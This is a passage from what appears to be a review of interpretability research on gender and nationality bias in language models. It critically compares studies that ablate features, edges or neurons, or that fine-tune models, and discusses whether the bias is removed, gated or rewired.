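### Removing bias and keeping recognition

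Shan and Mueller (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They asked whether a model can lose its stereotypes about professions and still recognise the gender of a name, and reported that it can for gender. Their main model was Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT.

They edited features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's vector as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time. Each number is a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable pattern, whereas a neuron often responds to several. Shan and Mueller ranked the features in each layer and zeroed the top 100, with four ways of choosing them:

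- Attribution picks features with a strong effect on the probability of the answer, estimated by integrated gradients.
- Correlation picks features whose activity rises and falls with the gender label.
- Intersection keeps only features that both rankings select.
- Non-overlap keeps the attribution features that the correlation ranking doesn't select.

Each prompt lists eight names or eight professions and asks the model to write "Male" or "Female" after each. The bias score for professions is 0 if a profession gets both labels equally often, and 1 if it always gets the same one. These are the results for features chosen on the name task:

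| Features removed | Accuracy on names | Bias on professions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| intersection | 87.5% | 0.688 |
| non-overlap | 88.1% | 0.638 |

Recognition persists in every row, but the bias hardly changes. If all professions were equally skewed, a fall from 0.686 to 0.644 would mean that a profession got its usual label in 93% of cases instead of 94%.

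The reduction may come from only three changed answers. Each of the 41 professions appears eight times. If one of eight identical labels changes, the score for that profession falls by 0.54, which is the published change for "CEO" and for "supervisor". If one of seven changes, the score falls by 0.59, the published change for "cook". Shan and Mueller report that nearly all other professions stayed the same, and these three changes account for 0.041 of the average fall of 0.042 *(the author's own calculation)*. If the edit changed only three of roughly 328 labels, the experiment is a weak test of whether it spares factual gender.

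The Winogender results support them better. In its 240 hardest sentences, the pronoun goes against the occupation's stereotype. Removing attribution features chosen on the profession task raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%, while accuracy on the other 480 fell only from about 83% to 82% *(again the author's calculation)*. But the other three selection methods, including intersection, which did nothing for the profession labels, raised accuracy on the hardest sentences almost as much, to between 78% and 79%. A comparison with random features would show how much the selection contributes.

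### Why the two studies may disagree

The size of the edit is one likely reason. Zeroing only ten neurons in Llama also looks harmless if one checks only which answer scores highest, as Shan and Mueller do for names. The expected answer still scores highest on 98.9% of the factual prompts, compared with 100% before. The damage becomes obvious when one zeroes 50 neurons or measures probabilities. Edits to race features in Gemma fit this explanation, since the most effective one reduced race bias on professions by 34% while accuracy on names fell by 2 points.

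Shan and Mueller tested factual gender with names, but not with words such as "sister" or "king". This matters too, because in GKnow, names share far fewer neurons with stereotypes than factual nouns do, so a repair can preserve the gender of "Mary" more easily than that of "sister".

Their result also depends on the prompt format. When the model had to write the label before the name instead of after it, removing attribution features again reduced gender bias but also lowered accuracy on names, which is the trade-off that Veloso and Schütze describe. The removed features may also have little to do with gender. The top ones respond to dates, numbers, program code and technical language. Shan and Mueller interpret these as signs of competence that the model associates with gender or race, but they might also help the model produce a neatly formatted list. Removing attribution features raised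 the perplexity of the formatted answers by 30% on average, which is consistent with the formatting explanation.

The studies have no model in common, because the autoencoders available for Llama gave attribution scores too low to use. Running the factual nouns of GKnow through the edited Gemma would compare the findings more directly. Until someone does this, the evidence for entanglement is stronger than the evidence against it, partly because the *Dual Debiasing* edit removed much of the factual gender in other Llama models despite its safeguard. This evidence does not rule out a careful repair. Veloso and Schütze warn only against unfiltered neuron ablation as the sole method. However, the filtered edit they tried, which zeroed only the neurons unique to the stereotype set, preserved factual gender but did not weaken the stereotype.

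## Removing bias-related connections in GPT-2 and Llama-2, and the effect on other tasks

A component that handles both stereotypes and factual gender passes its output to many later components, so a developer could leave it on and interrupt only some of its connections. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) tried this in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They conclude that gender bias and nationality bias each depend on a few connections, that fine-tuning changes which connections matter, and that corrupting these connections also harms unrelated language tasks.

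### Scoring every edge in three passes

Chandna and colleagues count 1,592,881 edges in Llama-2, so patching each one separately would take about 1.6 million runs per sentence. They used a shortcut called edge attribution patching, or EAP, from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. It needs three passes through the network:

1. Run the original sentence and store the output z of every component.
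2. Run a corrupted sentence, in which another word replaces the occupation, and store the outputs z′.
3. Run backwards from the result of the original sentence to get the gradient of the bias metric L at the input of every component.

The edge from component u to component v then gets the score

score(u, v) = | (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v) |

Replacing u's contribution only in v's input changes that input by z′_u − z_u, and the gradient estimates the effect on L. Suppose u outputs 4 for the original word and 1 for its replacement, and L rises by 0.02 for each unit increase in v's input. The edge's score is then 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. Plain EAP takes the gradient only at the original sentence, unlike EAP-IG, the later variant that Veloso and Schütze used.

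The estimate is rough. When Syed and colleagues compared it with real patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the scores were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend running ACDC afterwards on the edges that EAP keeps, but Chandna and colleagues ranked their edges with EAP alone.

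### Two metrics and two replacement words

The gender prompts put 320 professions into two sentences, "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". For each prompt, Chandna and colleagues take the ten most likely next words and add up the probabilities of the male words (P_m) and of the female words (P_f). They define two metrics:

- L₁ = average of (P_m − P_f)
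- L₂ = average of P_m

A model that gave male and female words equal probability would score 0 on L₁. L₂ has no such neutral value because it doesn't include the female words. Both metrics also fall if the model becomes less likely to predict gendered words. In an invented example where "him" has a probability of 30% and "her" 10%, L₁ is 0.20 and L₂ is 0.30. Damage that halves both probabilities also halves both metrics, but "him" is still three times as likely as "her".

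Chandna and colleagues chose L₂ for their main experiments because the selected edges alone reproduced its value more closely. This is true throughout for GPT-2 small, but for the gender prompts in Llama-2, the error is larger with L₂ in three of the four published comparisons and about the same in the fourth.

The prompts mostly measure a general preference for male words. In GPT-2 small, 293 of the 320 professions count as male-biased in the "mistake" sentence and 27 as female-biased. A tie counts as male, so a prompt with no gendered word among the ten most likely words would also count as male-biased.

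Chandna and colleagues created the corrupted sentences by replacing the profession with either "xyz" or "broadcaster", the profession for which the models' predictions were closest to neutral. "Xyz" also removes the information that the subject is a person, so an edge can score highly for carrying that information. "Broadcaster" still refers to a person and, unlike the "man" and "woman" used in the earlier searches, introduces no factual gender. The results below use "broadcaster" and L₂.

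### How many edges are "a few"

To test whether the bias is localized, Chandna and colleagues ablated the edges in order of their scores and watched L₂ fall. The table sets the number of edges needed for a 90% fall beside the much smaller number that they corrupted in their repair. *The percentages for the repair and the counts for the 90% fall are the author's own calculations.*

| Model | All edges | Needed for a 90% fall | Corrupted in the repair |
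|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,491 | up to 40%, or 13,000 | 400 (1.2%) |
| GPT-2 large | 810,703 | 60%, or 486,000 | 1,000 (0.12%) |
| Llama-2 | 1,592,881 | up to 40%, or 637,000 | 3,000 (0.19%) |

Hundreds of thousands of edges are too many to call "a few". The curves also lack a comparison with randomly chosen edges. Ablating 40% of a network's connections in any order might well stop it from predicting "him", and L₂ would then fall without any change in how the model treats men and women.

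The important edges are also spread across more layers than the conclusion suggests. In GPT-2 small, they are concentrated in layers 2 to 6. In Llama-2, they are in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, which is 14 of the 32 layers.

Many of the highest-scoring edges are ones that nearly any prediction would use, so interrupting them is likely to affect much more than pronouns. In Llama-2, the top edge for both gender sentences runs from the last MLP layer to the output. In GPT-2 small, it runs from the word embedding to the first MLP layer. In GPT-2 large, the edge from the last MLP layer to the output scores highest for both gender and nationality, although Chandna and colleagues report little overlap between the two biases overall.

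### What the other tasks lose

The repair runs the model on each sentence and on a corrupted copy, and feeds the copy's activations into the selected edges. This leaves the weights unchanged, but every input requires a second run, as well as choosing which word to replace and finding a suitable replacement.

Chandna and colleagues then tested two other abilities. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and CoNLL-2003 asks the model to find names of people, places and organisations. These are the changes for the gender edges, in per cent:

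| Model | Sentence used to find the edges | Bias | Acceptability | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | mistake | −21.9 | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| | miracle | −19.9 | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| GPT-2 large | mistake | −2.9 | −6.4 | −0.2 |
| | miracle | −1.2 | −10.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama-2 | mistake | −28.8 | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| | miracle | −25.0 | −7.1 | −3.9 |

Corrupting 0.19% of Llama-2's edges removes at least a quarter of its measured bias, which is better evidence that the bias is concentrated in a few edges than the 90% figure. The repair fails in GPT-2 large, where acceptability falls several times as much as bias does.

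The effect on other tasks varies even more for nationality bias. Removing the edges identified using one nationality sentence reduces bias in Llama-2 by 35% and doesn't measurably change performance on either task. In GPT-2 small, bias falls by 30% to 36%, but performance on the acceptability task also falls by 18% to 23%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the losses to edges that contribute to both bias and performance on general language tasks. To support this, they would need to show that corrupting the same number of random edges does less harm, but their preprint reports no such control.

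The corrupted copies are another problem. For the language tasks, Chandna and colleagues either replaced every noun with "XYZ" or swapped two randomly chosen words. The appendix lists both methods under CoLA, but one was presumably used for the named-entity task. Swapping two words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, and replacing every noun removes the names. The selected edges therefore receive wrong information about what the task tests, so the scores could fall even if those edges carried no gender information.

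### The missing control, for a different bias

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, did compare the selected edges with random ones. They studied "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue a sentence more positively after "we" than after "they". Their 660 prompts combine 165 identities with four sentence forms, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They applied EAP to the same three models and to Llama 3 8B, using a version of L₁ that compares happy and unhappy words.

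The table shows the effects of corrupting the top 1% of edges and of corrupting the same number of edges chosen at random from the highly active ones. HellaSwag tests whether a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. All figures are percentage falls, with the top edges first and the random edges second.

| Model | Bias | Acceptability (CoLA) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.2 / 1.6 | 9.3 / 13.0 | 7.0 / 5.5 |
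| GPT-2 large | 14.8 / 5.7 | 12.3 / 15.8 | 23.7 / 29.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4 / 6.3 | 18.2 / 16.4 | 64.2 / 65.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6 / 9.9 | 20.7 / 19.0 | 54.0 / 50.4 |

Corrupting the top edges lowers the bias score two to four times as much as corrupting random edges, so EAP does find edges that affect the score. Both sets of edges cause about the same damage to the other tasks. Prama and colleagues had planned to treat any damage beyond that from random edges as a sign of entanglement. They found no consistent extra damage but still concluded that the bias is entangled with general language ability. Their results fit a simpler explanation, that corrupting any 1% of a model's active connections harms its performance on other tasks.

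Removing the bias-related edges severely damages the models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rises by 440 in GPT-2 small and by more than 100,000 in Llama 3, and removing the random edges raises it even further in all four models. A model this damaged can't produce usable text, and Prama and colleagues accept that part of the fall in bias may come from this general disruption. They present the experiment as a test of what the edges do and advise against using it as a repair.

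In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, close to the 400 that Chandna and colleagues corrupted. Corrupting random edges in this model lowered acceptability by 13%, far more than the 1% to 3% from corrupting gender edges in the earlier study. The comparison is loose because the two studies corrupted their inputs differently, but it gives no reason to think gender edges are unusually important for grammar.

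Both studies' claims that bias is localized have a similar weakness. Prama and colleagues report that removing the top 5% of edges lowers "the EAP score" by at least 90% in GPT-2 small and Llama 3, and infer that a small set of edges carries most of the bias. But corrupting the top 5% reduced the bias itself by only 5.7% and 35.5%, respectively. The bias scores of 30-edge circuits also differed from the full model's score by 61% to 86% of that score (author's calculation).

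### Whether the same edges matter elsewhere

Chandna and colleagues found that the top gender edges overlap substantially between the "mistake" and "miracle" sentences. They take this as a sign that the models represent gender consistently. But the two sentences have the same grammar and length, and differ in only two words.

The nationality prompts are a harder test. One is "Afghan people are so", and the other puts "As expected," before it. The two prompts mean nearly the same thing, but their top edges barely overlap. If the gender sentences had also differed in structure, their edges might have overlapped just as little. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that this dependence on phrasing is widespread.

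Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text that describes every nationality positively, and separately on Shakespeare. They report that training on Shakespeare did not change the nationality bias, but the top edges changed in all three models. They describe a matching experiment for gender but publish no edge comparison from it, so the study doesn't establish that gender edges change as well.

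Prama and colleagues repeated the Shakespeare test and found large differences between models. In GPT-2 small, 88% to 92% of the top 300 edges stayed the same, whereas Chandna and colleagues saw noticeable changes in that model. About half stayed the same in Llama 3, but in Llama-2 only 2% of the edges for "we" prompts did.

After training aimed at the bias itself, none of Llama 3's top edges for "we" prompts remained, but 84% of the edges for "we" and "they" prompts combined did. This could be because the "they" prompts dominate the combined ranking, or because the ranking is unreliable.

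Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give reason to doubt the ranking. They worked with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. Even when they computed an edge's effect exactly, it varied strongly from one input to the next. Resampling the prompts, rephrasing them or changing the search settings produced very different circuits for the same model.

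The set of edges found can therefore change after fine-tuning for two reasons. The model may have been rewired so that the bias now depends on different edges, or the search may have selected different edges by chance. A researcher could distinguish these by running the search twice on the original model with different samples of prompts, and counting only changes larger than the difference between those two runs. Neither study reports this comparison. Prama and colleagues checked only that the overlaps exceed those of random sets of edges, which would share less than 1% of their edges.

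### Forgetting as the cost of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model against stereotypes also tends to lower its performance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, asked whether this loss comes from removing the stereotype or from the training in general. They trained BERT and Llama-3.2-1B on three kinds of news text, usually 10,000 samples of each:

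- Swapped text contains gendered words, but with the genders reversed, so that a cardiologist who was "he" becomes "she".
- Original text contains the same kind of sentences without the reversal.
- Neutral text contains no gendered words.

They distinguish two kinds of forgetting. Selective forgetting means losing the stereotypes, which they measure by how close the StereoSet score comes to 50. Overall forgetting means getting worse at predicting ordinary text, which they measure by perplexity. They also tested how well each model could then learn to classify the sentiment of a sentence. These are the results for BERT:

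| Training text | StereoSet score | Overall forgetting | Sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | settles near 50 | moderate | best |
| Original | also falls | about the same as swapped | about the same as swapped |
| Neutral | reaches 50, then tends to reverse | much greater | much worse |

The original text serves as a control, like the random edges in Prama and colleagues' experiment. Training on it does as much damage as training on the swapped text, even though it contains the usual stereotypes. The damage therefore comes from training the model on so much new text, and reversing the genders adds nothing to it. Liu and colleagues conclude that performance on the sentiment task tracks how much the model forgets overall and has little to do with losing the stereotypes.

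The results with the neutral text also show a weakness of StereoSet. BERT reached the ideal score of 50 after training on text with no gendered words, so a score near 50 can result from forgetting alone.

Two common remedies did not help. Adding neutral text to the swapped text increased forgetting and lowered sentiment accuracy in both models. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, similar to the one in DiffMask+, which discourages changes in the model's predictions. It barely affected forgetting in BERT. In Llama it limited forgetting, though perplexity still rose from 19 to 40. But it also prevented Llama from losing the stereotypes.

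Liu and colleagues say swapping needs so much training text because a swapped sentence links "she" not only to "cardiologist" but also to every neutral phrase around it, such as "give us a call this afternoon". To test this, they measured how similar BERT's vectors for neutral phrases are to those for "he" and "she", and took the larger of the two similarities. Training on swapped text lowered this figure, so the neutral phrases did change, but they became less similar to the gendered words, whereas the explanation predicts they would become more similar.

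The finding about forgetting is better supported than this explanation, but it comes from harsh training, since Liu and colleagues allowed up to 400 passes through the data, compared with at most 20 in Chintam and colleagues' study. The three kinds of text also gave similar results in Llama, so the evidence for a contrast with neutral text comes mainly from BERT. However, Chintam and colleagues' results on GPT-2 small are consistent with the explanation, because retraining ten random heads raised perplexity about as much as retraining the ten they had located.

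## Fine-tuning against bias, with the components measured before and after

Fine-tuning can bring a bias score close to its ideal value, as it did for Liu and colleagues' BERT, but the score does not show what changed inside the model. The training may have altered the component that links "nurse" with "she", or it may have left that component unchanged and reduced how much later layers use it. In the second case, a different kind of prompt or further training may bring the bias back.

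### Two changes with the same mediation score

Suppose that one component writes a signal s at the word "nurse", and that the later layers multiply this signal by g. The product s × g is the amount by which the logit of "she" ends up above the logit of "he". *The numbers in this example are invented.* Fine-tuning can lower the output from 2 to 0.2 in two ways:

| Model | s | g | Output | Indirect effect | Output with the base model's signal |
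|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Gated | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rewired | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2 |

Gating leaves the component's computation intact but weakens its influence on the output. Rewiring changes what the component computes, or which components perform the computation. To measure the indirect effect, we replace the component's activity with its activity from a sentence in which the signal is zero. The output then falls by the signal's contribution, which is 0.2 in both tuned models. A mediation score reflects the product of s and g, so we cannot tell from the score alone which of the two has changed.

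The last column shows a transplant between models. We run the nurse sentence in the base model, store the component's activity, and insert it into each tuned model while it runs the same sentence. The gated model still multiplies the signal by 0.1, so its output stays at 0.2. The rewired model passes the signal on in full, so its output returns to 2. Transplanting from the tuned models into the base model is a useful check, because the gated model's signal would produce an output of 2 there, while the rewired model's signal would produce only 0.2.

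One component's effect can fall while the bias stays the same. If fine-tuning lowers s to 0.2 but a second component starts to write 1.8, the first component's indirect effect falls by 90% while the output stays at 2. This is also rewiring, and a researcher who measured only the components from the original search would mistake it for a successful repair.

Erasure is the stronger claim that no part of the model still carries the association. A transplant can't establish this, because an erased model would respond to the base model's signal just as the rewired one does. A researcher has to search every layer for the signal, compare the result with chance, and check that the bias doesn't return with new kinds of prompts or after the later layers are retrained. Finding nothing is still only moderate evidence, since a better probe might find the signal.

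### Transplants, attention patterns and weights

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced the transplant, called cross-model activation patching. It compares Llama-7B with two fine-tuned versions that are better at entity tracking (keeping track of the things a text describes). Moving the output of one group of heads from a fine-tuned version into Llama-7B was enough to match the fine-tuned version's performance.

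The method relies on the two models using the same internal coordinates, which is plausible when one started from the other's weights. After heavy training, the coordinates may differ enough that the later layers can't use the transplanted signal, which would look like gating.

For an attention head, a researcher can also transplant only the attention weights. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) does this for the task of identifying which of two named people receives an object, and reports that each head in the original circuit performed its original function better after fine-tuning. For gender, the test would show whether a head still attends from "she" to "nurse" after fine-tuning. If it does, a fall in the head's effect must come from what the head copies or how later layers use it.

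Transplanting activity can't show whether a component writes a weaker signal because its own weights changed or because its input did. In another invented example, the component multiplies its input r by a weight w to produce a signal s. In the base model, r is 1 and w is 2, so s is 2. After fine-tuning, s is 0.2. Either w fell to 0.2, or w stayed at 2 and earlier layers now send an input of only 0.1. The activity is the same in both cases, but restoring the old weight raises s to 2 in the first and leaves it at 0.2 in the second.

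Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, developed a test of this kind. They copy one component's weights from a tuned model into its base model, keep the input fixed, and compute

score = average of (F with the copied weights − F in the base model) / (F in the tuned model − F in the base model)

Here F measures how closely an internal vector matches a direction that Sun and colleagues associate with following instructions. A score of 1 means that this one component's weights reproduce the whole difference between the models. The components with high scores were mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers collected and passed on what those components wrote. Such a head can look important under activation patching even if fine-tuning barely changed its weights. Sun and colleagues did not study bias, but F could equally be the logit difference between "she" and "he".

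We can also measure the signal at several layers and compare it with the output. If the gap between "nurse" and "electrician" is as wide at layer 20 as before fine-tuning, but the model no longer prefers different pronouns for them, the change lies after layer 20. If the gap has already shrunk in the first layers, fine-tuning changed something there.

### Mediation analysis before and after debiasing

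In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) were early to apply causal mediation analysis to a model before and after training against bias. They debiased GPT-2 small in two ways. One was counterfactual data augmentation, which trains the model on gender-swapped text, as Liu and colleagues did. The other was training with more dropout (randomly switching off more of the network at each step) to weaken associations between words. They then fine-tuned the original model and both debiased ones to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset.

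The mediation tests follow the 2020 study, with 169 professions in four templates. The table also gives two other measures of bias, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT. On CrowS-Pairs, a score of 50 is ideal. SEAT measures how closely the model's vectors link men's and women's names with attributes such as career or family, and a score of 0 means no link. The table shows one of SEAT's six parts.

| Version of GPT-2 | Total effect | CrowS-Pairs | SEAT 7b |
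|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.865 | 56.9 | 0.00 |
| Counterfactual data | 2.046 | 55.0 | 0.93 |
| Dropout | 1.858 | 57.6 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity training | 0.122 | 47.7 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual data, then toxicity | 0.116 | 50.0 | 1.17 |
| Dropout, then toxicity | 0.092 | 52.7 | 1.04 |

The bias measures give conflicting results. Dropout lowers the total effect by 35% but slightly raises the score on CrowS-Pairs, and both methods create a strong link on a part of SEAT where the original model had none. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that SEAT depends on names while the debiasing methods act on pronouns. They recommend testing any debiasing method on more than one measure.

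Toxicity training lowers the total effect by 96%, by far the largest change. Damage to the model is a more likely explanation than Jeoung and Diesner's suggestion that fine-tuning may work as an additional round of debiasing. A total effect of 0.122 means that replacing "engineer" with "woman" changes the ratio of "she" to "he" by only 12% on average, whereas even a model without stereotypes would have a large total effect on this test. The toxicity model seems to have lost the factual link between "woman" and "she" along with the stereotype, probably because training a model to label comments does nothing to preserve its ability to predict the next word. Jeoung and Diesner measured how well the models detect toxicity but not how well they still predict text.

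The published averages are also inconsistent. In the original model, the total effect is 3.964 for professions stereotyped as male and 30.227 for those stereotyped as female, yet the overall figure is 2.865, lower than both. In all three toxicity models, the overall figure matches the figure for male-stereotyped professions to three decimal places. The direction of the changes is probably right, but their sizes are hard to trust.

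### What the neuron and head results can show

Jeoung and Diesner found that the indirect effects of the top 2.5% of neurons (coordinates of a layer's output) are mainly in the first two layers, counting the word embedding as a layer. The largest changes after training are also in these layers. Jeoung and Diesner infer that harmful associations may originate there and advise developers to focus on those layers.

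The tests above show why this doesn't follow. As in the 2020 study, replacing the whole word embedding always produces the total effect. If the total effect falls by 96%, the joint effect of the embedding's neurons must fall by 96% too, wherever in the network the training made its changes. In the invented example, the embedding writes s and the rest of the network determines g. We would therefore expect a smaller effect in the first two layers whether the cause was gating in later layers, rewiring in early ones, or general damage.

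The three attention heads with the largest effects differ from model to model. They are in layer 0 in the original GPT-2, in layers 1 and 5 after training on counterfactual data, and in layer 10 after toxicity training. Jeoung and Diesner take this as a sign that debiasing and fine-tuning change how heads behave. It might be, but a head can leave the top three because its own effect shrank, another head's effect grew, or the ranking is unstable. Fine-tuning unrelated to bias can also reorder a ranking, as Chandna and colleagues saw for edges after training on Shakespeare.

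One example suggests that training on counterfactual data did not remove the stereotyped attention pattern of head 5-10, though it is only a single pair of sentences. In the trained model, this head puts an attention weight of about 0.5 on "keeper" in "The driver transported the housekeeper to job because she", and about 0.2 when the sentence ends in "he" instead. Vig and colleagues had found that the same head in the unmodified GPT-2 small also attended to the occupation that fits the stereotype of the pronoun. Jeoung and Diesner compared the top heads of different models, which are not the same heads. Recording the attention of head 5-10 in all six models would have been more informative.

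Transplanting activations from the original model into the debiased one could show where the change lies. A researcher would run "The engineer said that" through the original model, insert its residual stream after layer 1 into the debiased model at the same point, and let the debiased model finish the computation. If the original bias returned, the relevant changes would be in the layers up to that point. If not, the researcher would repeat the transplant after layer 2, then layer 3, until the bias came back.

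### Retraining only the last layer

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov ran a simpler test the same year in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). They trained RoBERTa to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. They changed the training text in different ways to reduce bias and measured the bias of the predictions. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns RoBERTa's vector into an occupation, and measured again. If the bias comes back, the vector must still contain the gender information that the old final layer had stopped using.

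The bias measure is based on the gap, within each occupation, between the shares of women and men that the model classifies correctly. It is the correlation between this gap and the percentage of women in the occupation, so a value near 0 is ideal. Encoded gender is a probe's score, and a higher score means that the person's gender is easier to read from the vector.

| Training text | Encoded gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
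|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by removing examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing examples until both genders are equally frequent in each occupation more than halves the bias and appears to be the best repair, but gender remains almost as easy to read from the vector, and retraining the last layer restores most of the bias. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. It is the clearest case of gating among these studies, although the bias barely returned on one measure, which compares the true occupations of the men and women who receive the same prediction. That score fell from 9.45 for the original text to 1.22 after balancing, and rose only to 1.32 after the last layer was retrained.

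A RoBERTa with random weights gets a probe score of 5.61, higher than the trained model's. Words such as "she" and "husband" state the person's gender, and even a random network passes on some of that information. The score therefore includes factual gender, so a high value does not mean that the model has learned a stereotype.

Orgad and colleagues' second task avoids this problem. The model has to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and the probe predicts an occupation's stereotypical gender from sentences with the pronouns hidden. The probe scores 0.83 on a model with random weights, 1.98 on the model trained on the original text, and 1.50 on one trained on text with added gender-swapped copies. Adding the swapped copies reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 to 2.3 points, and retraining the last layer raised it to 3.7. Most of the reduction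 remained, which is consistent with a partial change in the encoded stereotype itself.

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) applied the same kind of probe to BERT and RoBERTa before and after four debiasing methods. They report that some methods made gender easier to read from the models' vectors while reducing bias in their output. They also used biographies, so what became easier to read may be factual gender, which a good repair would keep.

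### Expressed and encoded bias on the same prompts

Two earlier studies had found only a weak relation between the bias models encode and the bias they express. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, suspected that the choice of methods explained this, and measured both kinds of bias on the same prompts. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. All three had already been post-trained, so "before fine-tuning" here means the released model, not a base model.

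The prompts describe a person without giving a gender, as in "Someone I know is a secretary,". Bouchouchi and colleagues combine six openings, such as "My friend" and "This person", with professions, sports, diseases, months, colours and languages. They expected a gender bias only for professions and sports, so the other four groups serve as controls.

The test for expressed bias has the model complete each prompt ten times, which gives 60 completions per profession. A larger Llama model then labels each completion as female, male or neutral, using only explicit signs such as pronouns. A profession's bias score is positive if its completions are mostly female and negative if they are mostly male. A polarisation score summarises how strongly a whole group, such as professions, leans towards one gender or the other.

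To measure encoded bias, they first find a gender direction in each layer. They take pairs of sentences that differ in gender, subtract the activity for the male sentence from the activity for the female one, and average the differences to get Δ. The direction is

v = Σ⁻¹Δ / ‖Σ⁻¹Δ‖

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to coordinates where the difference varies a lot from pair to pair. With invented numbers, suppose that Δ is (2, 2), and that the variance is 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. Then Σ⁻¹Δ is (2, 0.5), and v is about (0.97, 0.24), so it relies mainly on the more consistent coordinate. The position of "nurse" or "electrician" along v, on the same neutral prompts, is its encoded score.

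### What the fine-tuning changed

Bouchouchi and colleagues fine-tuned each model against gender bias with LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. In Llama, the bias score of "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17. Professions and sports moved close to the control groups, though less so in Mistral, and the controls hardly changed. General ability changed little. The largest losses in any of the three models were 1.3 points on MMLU and 3.2 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

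The encoded scores changed much less. In layer 20 of Llama's 32, the distance between female-leaning and male-leaning professions shrank slightly. Over all layers, the encoded polarisation of professions and sports fell but stayed above the range expected by chance, so fine-tuning did not erase it completely.

Fine-tuning also preserved the order of the professions' encoded scores. Before fine-tuning, the professions that Llama encoded as most female were the ones it most often completed with a woman. The encoded scores after fine-tuning predicted the original model's expressed bias about as well as the original encoded scores did. These predictions were measured by rank correlation, which ignores the size of the bias. If three professions had scores of −0.90, 0.20 and 0.80 before and −0.17, 0.04 and 0.15 after, the correlation would be perfect. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) also found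 that encoded and expressed stereotypes were correlated (0.55) in the chat version of Llama-2.

A correlation does not show that the model uses the direction, so Bouchouchi and colleagues removed it from the model's activations while the model ran. In the released Llama, this lowered the polarisation of professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about as much as fine-tuning did. An adversarial instruction raised the fine-tuned model's polarisation to 0.39, and removing the direction lowered it to 0.11. The model therefore seems to use the same gender information before and after fine-tuning. However, the published experiments do not include removing a random direction for comparison. The direction also comes from pairs of female and male sentences, so removing it probably damages the model's handling of factual gender.

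Bouchouchi and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning mainly controls whether the model expresses what it encodes. In the invented example's terms, g fell a lot and s fell a little. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) gives a similar account of image-describing models, which can encode a florist as female and still answer "male".

The return of the bias under an adversarial instruction is weaker support than it looks. A person without prejudice can still list common stereotypes when asked, and the same may be true of a model. The result shows that Llama can still produce the stereotypes, but not how often it would use them in ordinary conversations.

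### A learned habit of writing "they"

The completions became more neutral after fine-tuning, which could also explain, without gating, why expressed bias fell while encoded bias barely changed. A neutral completion brings the bias score closer to zero. Suppose that the score is the female share minus the male share, and that 54 of the 60 electricians were men before fine-tuning, 10 were men after it, and none were women in either case *(the author's own illustration)*. The score would then go from −0.90 to −0.17, as it did, although the model never wrote about a female electrician. The training would have added a preference for "they" without changing the relation between "he" and "she".

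The published examples fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, one of Llama's completions about a secretary says "She is married with one child". Afterwards, one says that "they are being asked to take on more responsibilities". For many purposes the change to "they" is a good result, because the prompt doesn't give the secretary's gender. But the lower score doesn't show that the association between secretaries and women has weakened.

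Bouchouchi and colleagues also tested the same professions in two more realistic tasks, writing a short reading text for learners of English and writing a bedtime story. In Llama, fine-tuning lowered the polarisation of the reading texts from 0.28 to 0.08 but did not lower that of the stories. The encoded polarisation stayed high in both tasks, and removing the gender direction reduced the expressed bias in both.

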